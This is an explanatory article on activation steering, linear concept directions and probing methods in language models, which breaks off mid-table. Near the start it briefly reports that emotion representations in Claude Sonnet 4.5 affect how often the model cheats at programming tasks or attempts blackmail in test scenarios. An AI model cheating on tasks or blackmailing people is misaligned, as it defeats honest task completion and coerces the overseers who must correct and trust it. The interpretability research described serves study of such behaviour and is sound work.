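# Activation steering and linear concept directions, the methods behind emotion vectors

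## Residual streams, directions and steering vectors

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its weights, the parameters set during training. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a chosen vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word. This shifts the text, for example towards a topic or away from a hostile tone. The method is linked to the hypothesis that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations.

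In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied linear concept directions and activation steering to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reported that the model contains representations of emotion concepts, such as "desperate" and "calm", which influence its behaviour, including how often it cheats at programming tasks or attempts blackmail in test scenarios. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. Evaluating such claims requires a few terms, mostly from school geometry, applied here to long lists of numbers.

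### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. For example, attention can add information about a noun to the vector for a later "it" that refers to that noun.

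Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a learned matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its result. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. In steering, an experimenter adds a vector to the stream partway through the model, as a layer would, and every later layer reads the altered sum.

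An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, and Qwen2.5 7B, from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations in Llama 2 7B, or about 13 million numbers.

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would change the coordinates but leave the model's behaviour identical. A direction keeps its role in the model when it is rotated with the space, but a fixed coordinate such as the 517th number generally does not, which is one reason researchers look for concepts in directions. Whether models actually represent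 concepts as directions is an empirical question.

### Measuring along a direction

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. A vector's length, which papers usually call its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the activation h = (3, 1) has length √10, or about 3.16. A unit vector, such as v = (0.6, 0.8), has length 1 and represents only a direction.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For h and v, it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. When one vector is a unit vector, the dot product is also the projection, which is how far the other vector extends along the unit vector's direction. So h has a projection of 2.6 on v. If v were a direction for sadness, 2.6 would be the activation's sadness reading.

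Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Here it is 2.6 / 3.16, or 0.82. If every entry of h doubles, its projection on v also doubles, but its cosine similarity with v stays the same.

Intuition from two dimensions misleads in one respect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions drawn at random are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity within about 0.05 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions, which would look like a weak relation on paper, is then far more than chance would give. (That baseline is itself a little too generous, because directions computed from real text tend to share components that have nothing to do with the concepts.)

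Principal components describe how a set of vectors varies. The first is the direction along which the set spreads out most, and each later one is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all those before it. For example, the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a variance of 4.5 along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical one, so the first component is horizontal and accounts for 90% of the total variance. Researchers use principal components to find the main axes that organise a set of concept directions, and to remove from a concept direction the variation that also appears in neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues do both. The first component captures the largest variation in the set, which may not be the variation the researcher wants to study.

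### From activations to next-token scores

After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix to turn the final activation into a choice of word. This matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final activation with a token's vector is that token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

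Because every layer adds to the same stream, researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer. This method is called the logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes its output as the model's prediction on the assumption that later layers add nothing more. Multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix likewise gives each token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the direction would promote most if it went straight to the output. This is a quick way to check what a direction might mean, but it ignores everything that later layers would do, and in some models the logit lens does not give plausible predictions.

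### Reading a concept and writing one

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a concept from activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from positive and negative sentences, fits a direction and a threshold so that projections onto the direction separate the two groups, and then measures accuracy on sentences not used in the fitting. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, warn that an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels but gives no evidence that the model uses the information in its predictions. The probe may have learned the task itself from incidental information in the activations, so some researchers train a second probe on randomised labels for comparison.

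A steering vector does the writing. It is a concept direction that an experimenter adds to activations in order to change the output:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is the multiplier that sets the steering strength, and h' is the activation that the rest of the model receives. A negative α steers away from the concept. The experimenter also has to choose the layer and which tokens' activations to change. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) adds the same vector at every position of the prompt, while others change only the last position.

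In the two-dimensional example, with α = 2, the new activation is (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). Its projection on v is 4.2 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 4.6, which is higher than before by 2, the value of α. The projection on the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is still −1.8, so nothing else has changed at this layer. Later layers will spread the change to other directions.

Suppose that a probe along v labels an activation "sad" when its projection exceeds 3. Steering has just changed the label, but it would have done so for any unit vector v, meaningful or random, because adding αv always raises the projection on v by α. Evidence that v is meaningful must come from a change in the text the model goes on to write.

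Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish two ways that change can come about. The added αv travels up the residual stream to the unembedding, where it raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point the same way. Later layers also read the altered stream and compute different updates from it. If only the first route mattered, steering would do little more than favour certain words. The second route is the one that could alter a preference or a decision.

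Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, sort the ways of controlling a trained model by what each one changes. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, so its effects last until someone trains the model again. Prompting changes the input text. Steering changes the activations, and only while the experimenter is adding the vector. It can be combined with a prompt and usually needs less data than fine-tuning, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Prompting and steering overlap, because a prompt works by changing the activations of the tokens that follow. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering in which the change to the activations differs from token to token. Some papers use "steering" to include prompting, but here it means changing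 activations directly.

### Steering strength

How strongly a given α pushes the activations depends on the length of v relative to theirs, and activation length varies widely between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average activation lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. A vector of length 35 would be as long as the typical activation in the Llama model but only about 2% as long in the Qwen model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore tried coefficients up to 1,000 in Qwen and only up to 10 in Llama.

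The remedy is to state strength as a ratio:

relative strength = length of the added vector / average length of the activations at that layer

Steering strength can be expressed as a fraction of the average activation's length. If the average activation has length 10, steering at strength 0.5 means adding a vector of length 5. Sofroniew and colleagues use this convention, with the average taken over a large dataset, and their experiments include strengths of 0.05 and 0.5. Raj uses the same ratio to compare models, after rescaling his steering vectors to a common length within each layer.

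The ratio is the better measure because modern models normalise an activation, rescaling it to a standard size, before each block processes it. A block therefore responds to the proportions of the mixture and hardly at all to its absolute size. A push of 5 makes up a large part of the block's input when the activation has length 10, but very little of it when the activation has length 1,000.

The ratio can still be misread, because papers divide by different lengths. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to each activation's own length rather than to an average. This matters when lengths differ between tokens, as they do in the Qwen model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered. The average length of 1,577 comes from prompt tokens, including the formatting tokens around the user's message, while tokens that the model generates average about 840.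 A push of 1,000 is therefore 0.63 times the average for prompt tokens but 1.19 times the average for generated tokens.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that handles both images and text, instead measures the push in units of the steering vector. One unit is the average difference between the model's activations on frightening and neutral scenes. Those differences had lengths of 33 to 59, against 244 to 391 for the activations, so a relative strength of 1 would have been roughly seven times the natural difference, and 0.5 would have been three or four times it. A relative strength well below 1 can therefore be extreme compared with the variation that the concept normally produces.

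Steering has no visible effect if it is too weak and ruins the text if it is too strong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain mathematically why strong steering ruins the text. As the steering strength α grows without limit, normalisation leaves less and less of the original activation, and the logits converge on those that the steering vector alone would produce. The model then predicts the same few tokens whatever the user wrote.

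The result for small α is only a rough guide, because it comes from a simplified model in which each concept is a fixed set of tokens. In that model, the damage to general prediction grows with the square of α, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the damage. Tests on eleven real language models showed the same shape near zero. Prediction of ordinary web text got worse as α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large values. The share of outputs that showed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. In some cases this curve broke down because punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens and the output degenerated. A usable strength, where one exists, lies between the point where the share starts to rise steeply and the point where the output degenerates, and experimenters still find it largely by trying values.

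## The hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent some or all features as directions. A feature here is any property of the input that a researcher tries to read or change, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes. Reading a feature by projection, or adding a steering vector for it, is useful only if the model represents that feature as a direction.

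### Word analogies

The idea became prominent through word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig studied the word vectors of recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. They found that pairs of words with the same relationship differed by roughly the same offset. For example, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" was roughly equal to "woman" minus "man". If the offset is the same for every such pair, it is a gender vector, and adding it to "king" gives approximately "queen".

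Researchers turned this into a test. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they compute b − a + c and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score depended heavily on the questions. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly reached 75% on analogy questions of this form but fell below 30% on BATS, a larger test from 2016.

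Offsets can be roughly parallel and still score low, because the computed point has to land closer to the right word than to any other word in the vocabulary. But the drop shows that a few appealing examples, or one favourable test set, are weak evidence about relations in general.

The current wording of the hypothesis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

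### Fitting many features into few dimensions

There is an obvious difficulty. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that models get round the limit by superposition: they use far more directions than there are dimensions and accept that the directions are only nearly perpendicular. An activation is then a weighted sum,

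h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where each a is the direction of one feature and each z is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the z values are zero, because any given text is about only a few things.

Three features in a plane can have directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the feature is easy to identify. If the first two are both present with strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the projection for each of those two features is half what it would be if that feature were present alone. Superposition causes this interference, which grows with the number of features present at once.

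The number of features an activation can hold depends on how the model has to recover them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum like the one above. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each z from the activation. Accessibility also matters inside the model, because a layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron can pick out a linearly accessible feature in a single step.

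Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are present at once. Older results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if any recovery method is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that linear recovery requires between about (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore has to grow roughly with k² rather than k. But m still appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

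The proof of the upper figure uses random directions. With 4,096 dimensions, five features present at a time, strengths between −1 and 1 and a tolerated error of 0.5, it guarantees room for about 28,000 features. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, to nearly 800 million. Allowing ten features at a time instead of five requires four times as many dimensions for the same guarantee. These figures establish that there is room for superposition, but they do not show whether trained models arrange their features this way.

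Garg and colleagues also show that the direction that represents a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. For example, if the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), the two are far from perpendicular. The probe (1, −0.75) still recovers "cat" exactly, because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. The probe must be perpendicular to the other feature's direction, even when the two features' directions overlap.

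A direction that works perfectly for reading a concept can be a poor choice for steering. Adding the direction (1, 0) adds one unit of "cat" and nothing else, whereas adding the probe (1, −0.75) adds about 1.56 units of "cat" and removes about 0.94 units of "happy". Garg and colleagues prove that the directions for reading and writing a concept must nearly coincide if both are restricted to about unit length and the recovery error is small, but the hypothesis itself doesn't impose that restriction.

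### Three senses of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out three things that people had meant by a linear representation:

- **Subspace.** The differences between all pairs such as "king" and "queen" lie along one common line.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the value of the concept.
- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

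Their analysis relates the three senses at the point where the model scores the next token. A token's score is the dot product of the final activation h with the token's unembedding vector u, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are h · (u_queen − u_king). The subspace sense implies the measurement sense because, if the differences for all male–female pairs are parallel, a single direction measures gender for every pair, up to a positive multiplier that can vary from pair to pair.

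Intervening on a concept requires a second direction. Adding αv to h changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by αv · (u_queen − u_king), and those of the French "roi" against "king" by αv · (u_roi − u_king). To change gender without changing language, v must have a positive dot product with u_queen − u_king and a dot product of zero with u_roi − u_king. This is the same problem as in the "cat" and "happy" example, with the probe fixed and the steering vector unknown.

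Whether the two directions are the same depends on how one measures angles. Doubling the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halving the first coordinate of every final activation would leave all the scores unchanged. But the perpendicular unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Since training depends only on the scores, it cannot select one of these geometries over the other.

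Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They define a causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary dot product between unembedding vectors and makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that, given enough separable concepts, this product converts the direction used to measure each concept into the direction used to steer it.

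To estimate the product, they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of a separable one. A random word's being French tells one little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a simple formula:

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how far they spread in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying a measuring direction by C⁻¹ gives the steering direction. The assumption does not settle the product completely, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest of the versions that remained.

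Park et al. tested the linear representation hypothesis on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with 27 concepts: 22 from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), four pairs of languages, and one that contrasts common words with rarer synonyms. For each pair of words, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the pair they had left out lined up with it. The pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs of words did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. A direction computed from French and Spanish words also separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not.

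In the steering test, adding the male-to-female vector for the prompt "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. The same vector left the choice between "king" and "King" almost unchanged, as the theory predicts, because capitalisation is unrelated to gender.

Park and colleagues' finding that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under their product is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) objected that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. The alignment of held-out pairs and the selective effect on "king" and "queen" are stronger evidence because they do not depend on this finding.

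The method also needs pairs of single tokens that differ in just one respect. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that concepts like truthfulness have no such pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the formal account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

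Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude more generally that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses about different mathematical objects. Multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix A turns a steering vector v into Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w) to give the same readings. Although both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers, comparing them by cosine similarity assumes a choice of geometry. A high cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they capture the same thing.

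### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) investigate why linear representations might arise in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified model of language, each next token corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and the context determines some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to a royal but leaves the gender open, so both "king" and "queen" remain possible.

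Their first argument is about probabilities. If the odds of male versus female don't depend on the other concepts, a model that has learned those odds correctly must have parallel differences for all male–female pairs, at least within the part of the space that the open contexts span. Real concepts rarely have constant odds, so this argument covers only special cases.

The second argument concerns gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce prediction error. When the context requires a woman, the probability of "king" should be practically zero compared with that of "queen", and the softmax function approaches that ratio only if h · (u_queen − u_king) keeps growing. Contexts that require a man push the same dot product the other way. If the contexts' activations stay fixed, u_queen − u_king is in effect a classifier that separates female contexts from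 male ones. Gradient descent on such a problem tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The difference u_woman − u_man has to separate the same groups, so it converges on the same direction.

Jiang and colleagues proved this for a reduced version of training, with a single concept and two contexts. They then ran simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated probabilities. Differences for the same concept were almost parallel, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. In Llama 2, they compared the same sentences in two languages and found that, for example, the French–Spanish difference between contexts aligned better with related word-level concepts than with unrelated ones. These cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations, which they attribute to the complexity of real language. They also suggest that abstract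 concepts may not lie along a single dimension.

Both proofs apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress. They rely on a formula in which a token's probability depends on the dot product of an activation with that token's unembedding vector, which is true only of the final activation. An activation in a middle layer still has to pass through more attention and feed-forward blocks, whose effect on it is not linear. Park and colleagues state that they do not deal with intermediate layers.

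Adding αv to an activation raises its projection on v, and Lee and colleagues use this fact to connect the three senses at any layer. This is true of any vector v, as in the sadness example, so it isn't evidence that v represents a concept.

The experimental evidence for linear directions is strongest in the middle layers. In a study of hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness that Lee and colleagues cite, probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. Probes for times and places stopped improving about halfway through the network. The clearest cases of non-linear structure came mostly from the last layer, where the theory predicts linearity. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The theorems make linear directions plausible, but until someone solves this problem, they do not justify steering at a middle layer.

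### The strong claim and its counterexamples

Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the wording of Elhage and colleagues could mean either that all the features a network uses are linear directions (the strong claim) or that some are (the weak claim). Many cases support the weak claim, including the latitude and longitude of places, the political leaning of a text and the sentiment of film reviews. The strong claim is easier to refute, since one counterexample is enough.

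The best-studied counterexamples are the days of the week and the months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They started with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and grouped directions with high cosine similarity. Then they examined the shape the activations formed within each group. In GPT-2 small, days, months and the years of the 20th century lay in order around circles, as did days and months in Mistral 7B.

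Points that fill a plane may represent two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude, for example, could each be a feature in its own right. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. They scored 1,000 groups of directions from GPT-2 with approximate measures of these two properties, and the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

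A circle suits the days of the week because it keeps each day next to both of its neighbours, whereas a line from Monday to Sunday puts those two neighbouring days at opposite ends. If the seven days are equally spaced around the circle, with Monday at zero degrees, Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection onto the axis through Monday. A probe along that axis therefore cannot distinguish them, so identifying the day takes two coordinates.

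To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The researchers located the circle in the activations on the word for the starting day, replaced that day's point with another day's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried other points inside and outside the circle, the point's angle largely determined which day Mistral chose.

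These features are still linear in a broader sense, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, because each circle lies in a plane within activation space. But they don't fit the idea that each concept corresponds to a single line, and this limits steering vectors. For example, if the days lie on a circle of radius 1, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to Thursday's position gives a point well outside the circle, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday and a little nearer to Thursday, instead of Friday. Moving one day later is a rotation, and no fixed vector can produce it for every day.

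Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that the open models GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral that, like a spiral staircase, combines a steady progression with a cycle. Other researchers found a spiral for the elements of the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a case that departs further from the hypothesis. Small recurrent networks represented a token's position in a sequence as nested layers, like an onion's, with the size of the vector rather than its direction marking the position. A probe that measures only direction would miss this. However, current language models use a different architecture, the transformer, and the examples found there are mostly curves that fit in a few dimensions. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features of this kind, and they do not know whether such features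 are rare or their method overlooked them.

### The Othello probes

An experiment on the board game Othello shows that an apparent counterexample to the hypothesis can depend on how researchers describe the feature. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs. Researchers trained a small GPT-style network only on sequences of moves, then tested whether its activations represented the state of the board. Their linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of the network's seven layers.

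Once one knows whose turn it is, labelling discs "mine" or "yours" gives the same information as labelling them black or white, but a linear probe may be able to read only one of the two labels. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers: it is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two numbers separates black discs from white ones. So if the network stores ownership and turn along separate directions, a linear probe for colour must fail, even though the activations contain enough information to work it out.

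A failed probe therefore shows only that the feature, as the researcher defined it, is not linear at that place. Success with one definition also doesn't show that the feature is linear under another definition with the same name. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which Park and colleagues studied using pairs such as "king" and "queen", while Anthropic researchers studied gender bias in sentences about, for instance, a nurse. Someone looking for a direction for fear has to decide whether it is the speaker's fear, the listener's or that of a character in a story.

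If a researcher may redefine a feature until a probe succeeds, no result can refute the weak form of the hypothesis, because any failure can be explained by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". This objection doesn't apply to the mine-or-yours result, because the new definition was natural for a network that predicts both players' moves, and the probe's accuracy was nearly perfect. A less natural definition with a modest gain in accuracy would be more suspect.

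### Frequency in the training data

If some features are linear and others are not, it would help to know what makes the difference. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an answer in the training data. They studied relations between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and asked whether one linear formula could carry every subject to its object:

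h_object = W h_subject + b

Here h_subject is the activation for the subject at an intermediate layer, h_object is the final activation for the object, and the matrix W and vector b are the same for all pairs in the relation. The offset from "king" to "queen" is the special case in which W leaves the vector unchanged and the formula only adds b. The formula is therefore more general than a single concept direction.

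Earlier work had found that a linear formula captured some relations well, such as country and capital, but others poorly, such as company and chief executive. The models had learned the facts in both cases. Merullo and colleagues found that linear formulas tend to work only when the subject and object often appear together in the training data.

This makes the hypothesis more useful, because it predicts where linear structure should be missing. But the finding is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequent co-occurrence causes the structure and whether other factors contribute. The finding also concerns facts about named things, so it does not directly show whether the same holds for moods or character traits, which have no fixed list of subjects and objects.

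### A claim that could be false

Lee and colleagues conclude that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They propose specifying four things before testing any claim: the model, the place in the model (such as the layer), the exact definition of the feature, and the data used for evaluation. For example, "Language models represent desperation as a direction" is too vague to refute, but an experiment could refute the claim that a linear probe at layer 20 of a given model can classify whether the narrators of a given set of stories are desperate, with at most 5% errors.

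Even a claim this specific could mean two things, which Lee and colleagues call the formation and the use of a representation. Formation is how the input produces the activation. A feature is linearly represented in this sense if, for some W and b, the average error of the prediction Wh + b stays below a tolerance fixed as part of the claim. Probes test this. Use is how the activation affects the output. The model uses the representation if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's behavior. Steering and other interventions test this, though a convincing test also needs controls, such as a random vector of the same length.

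In the calendar experiments, GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as guessing would give, so there is no evidence that it uses the circle for this task. In Mistral 7B, moving the representation around the circle changed the answer, which is evidence that the model uses it.

Most of the papers that Lee and colleagues classify use the hypothesis to justify choosing linear tools and do not test it. If it fails for a particular model, layer and feature, their observations still hold for the models studied, but the case for using a linear method is weaker, especially if nobody tried a non-linear alternative. A steering study in the middle layers of a new model therefore needs its own evidence of both formation and use. It cannot rely on a theorem about the last layer of Llama 2 or on a successful probe for another feature.

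## How a concept direction is computed from activations

Researchers use several methods to compute a concept direction, and two methods applied to the same concept in the same model can give noticeably different vectors. Most methods start with activations from texts that show the concept and texts that do not. One of the earliest started instead with the sentence the model was supposed to write.

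### Searching for a vector that produces a sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a single added vector could make a language model write a chosen sentence. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation. Starting from a random vector v, they added it to the activations and computed the probability of the target sentence, token by token. Gradient descent then adjusted v, leaving the weights alone, to maximise

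Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, v)

where xₜ is the sentence's t-th token. The input is one sentence and the output is one vector. In the middle of the network this worked almost perfectly. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text that runs from 0 to 100, the score was 100 at layer 6, but only 34 at the embedding and 7 just before the unembedding.

Such a vector represents a sentence, but it may only store the words. It is large enough to do so, since it takes up 1,536 bytes at 16 bits per number, while a 128-word sentence takes up roughly 900 bytes in plain text. To test whether the vectors only store words, Subramani and colleagues repeated the search with shuffled sentences and random strings of tokens. Recovery was worse for shuffled sentences and worst for random strings, so the search relies partly on what the model has learned about language.

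To find a direction for sentiment, the researchers computed vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant and shop reviews, then subtracted the average of one group from the average of the other. Adding twice this offset to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made the model write that the desserts were very tasty. Changing reviews from positive to negative produced less fluent text, and at 1.5 times the offset one review turned into a loop about a bitter taste. Researchers can also apply the same subtraction to ordinary activations, without any search.

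### The mean difference

The mean difference is the simplest recipe:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The concept direction is μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation over texts with the concept and μ₋ is the average over texts without it, both at the same layer. The experimenter chooses which tokens to use, such as only the last token of each text or the average over all of them. Two of the best-known steering methods subtract activations this way, Activation Addition for a single pair of prompts and Contrastive Activation Addition for many pairs.

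The method works because subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels any property that is equally common in both, such as a mention of the weather. Its weakness is that any property that is more common in one group stays in the vector.

### Why a probe finds a different direction

A linear probe for the same concept also gives a direction, its weight vector, which can differ from the mean difference. The earlier example, with "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), shows why. Suppose the texts are split equally among four kinds: neither feature, only happy, only about cats, and both. Their activations are (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (1.6, 0.8). The cat texts average (1.3, 0.4) and the others average (0.3, 0.4), so the mean difference is (1, 0), the "cat" direction.

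Logistic regression trains a probe to find the direction that best separates the groups. When a line can separate them completely, training converges on the direction with the widest gap between them. Along (1, 0), the texts without cats have projections of 0 and 0.6 and the cat texts have projections of 1 and 1.6, so the gap is 0.4. Along (0.8, −0.6), the texts without cats all have a projection of 0 and the cat texts all have a projection of 0.8, so the gap is twice as wide. Training therefore converges on (0.8, −0.6), which is the earlier probe (1, −0.75) rescaled to length 1. Steering with it would remove some happiness.

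Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this as a weakness of logistic regression for finding feature directions. They also give a formula that connects the two directions:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. If both groups are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with the same covariance, w is the direction that logistic regression finds. It coincides with the mean difference when the activations spread equally in all directions, and it turns away from the mean difference when some other feature that overlaps with the concept varies a lot.

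*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes logistic regression as a statistical method, and the mean difference and support vector machines (another kind of linear classifier) as geometric ones. This grouping does not predict which methods give similar directions. A support vector machine also finds the direction with the widest gap, so in the cat example its direction would be close to the one from logistic regression.

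### Intervening with each direction

Marks and Tegmark tested both directions in Llama 2 13B and 70B. They computed them from simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The prompt showed two labelled examples and asked the model to label a third statement TRUE or FALSE. They added each direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, at the tokens where earlier tests had located the relevant information.

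The effect is 0 if the labels did not change, and 1 if the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as false ones.

| Statements used to compute the direction | Model | False to true: probe | False to true: mean difference | True to false: probe | True to false: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13B | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
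| Cities and their negations | 13B | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Cities | 70B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 70B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

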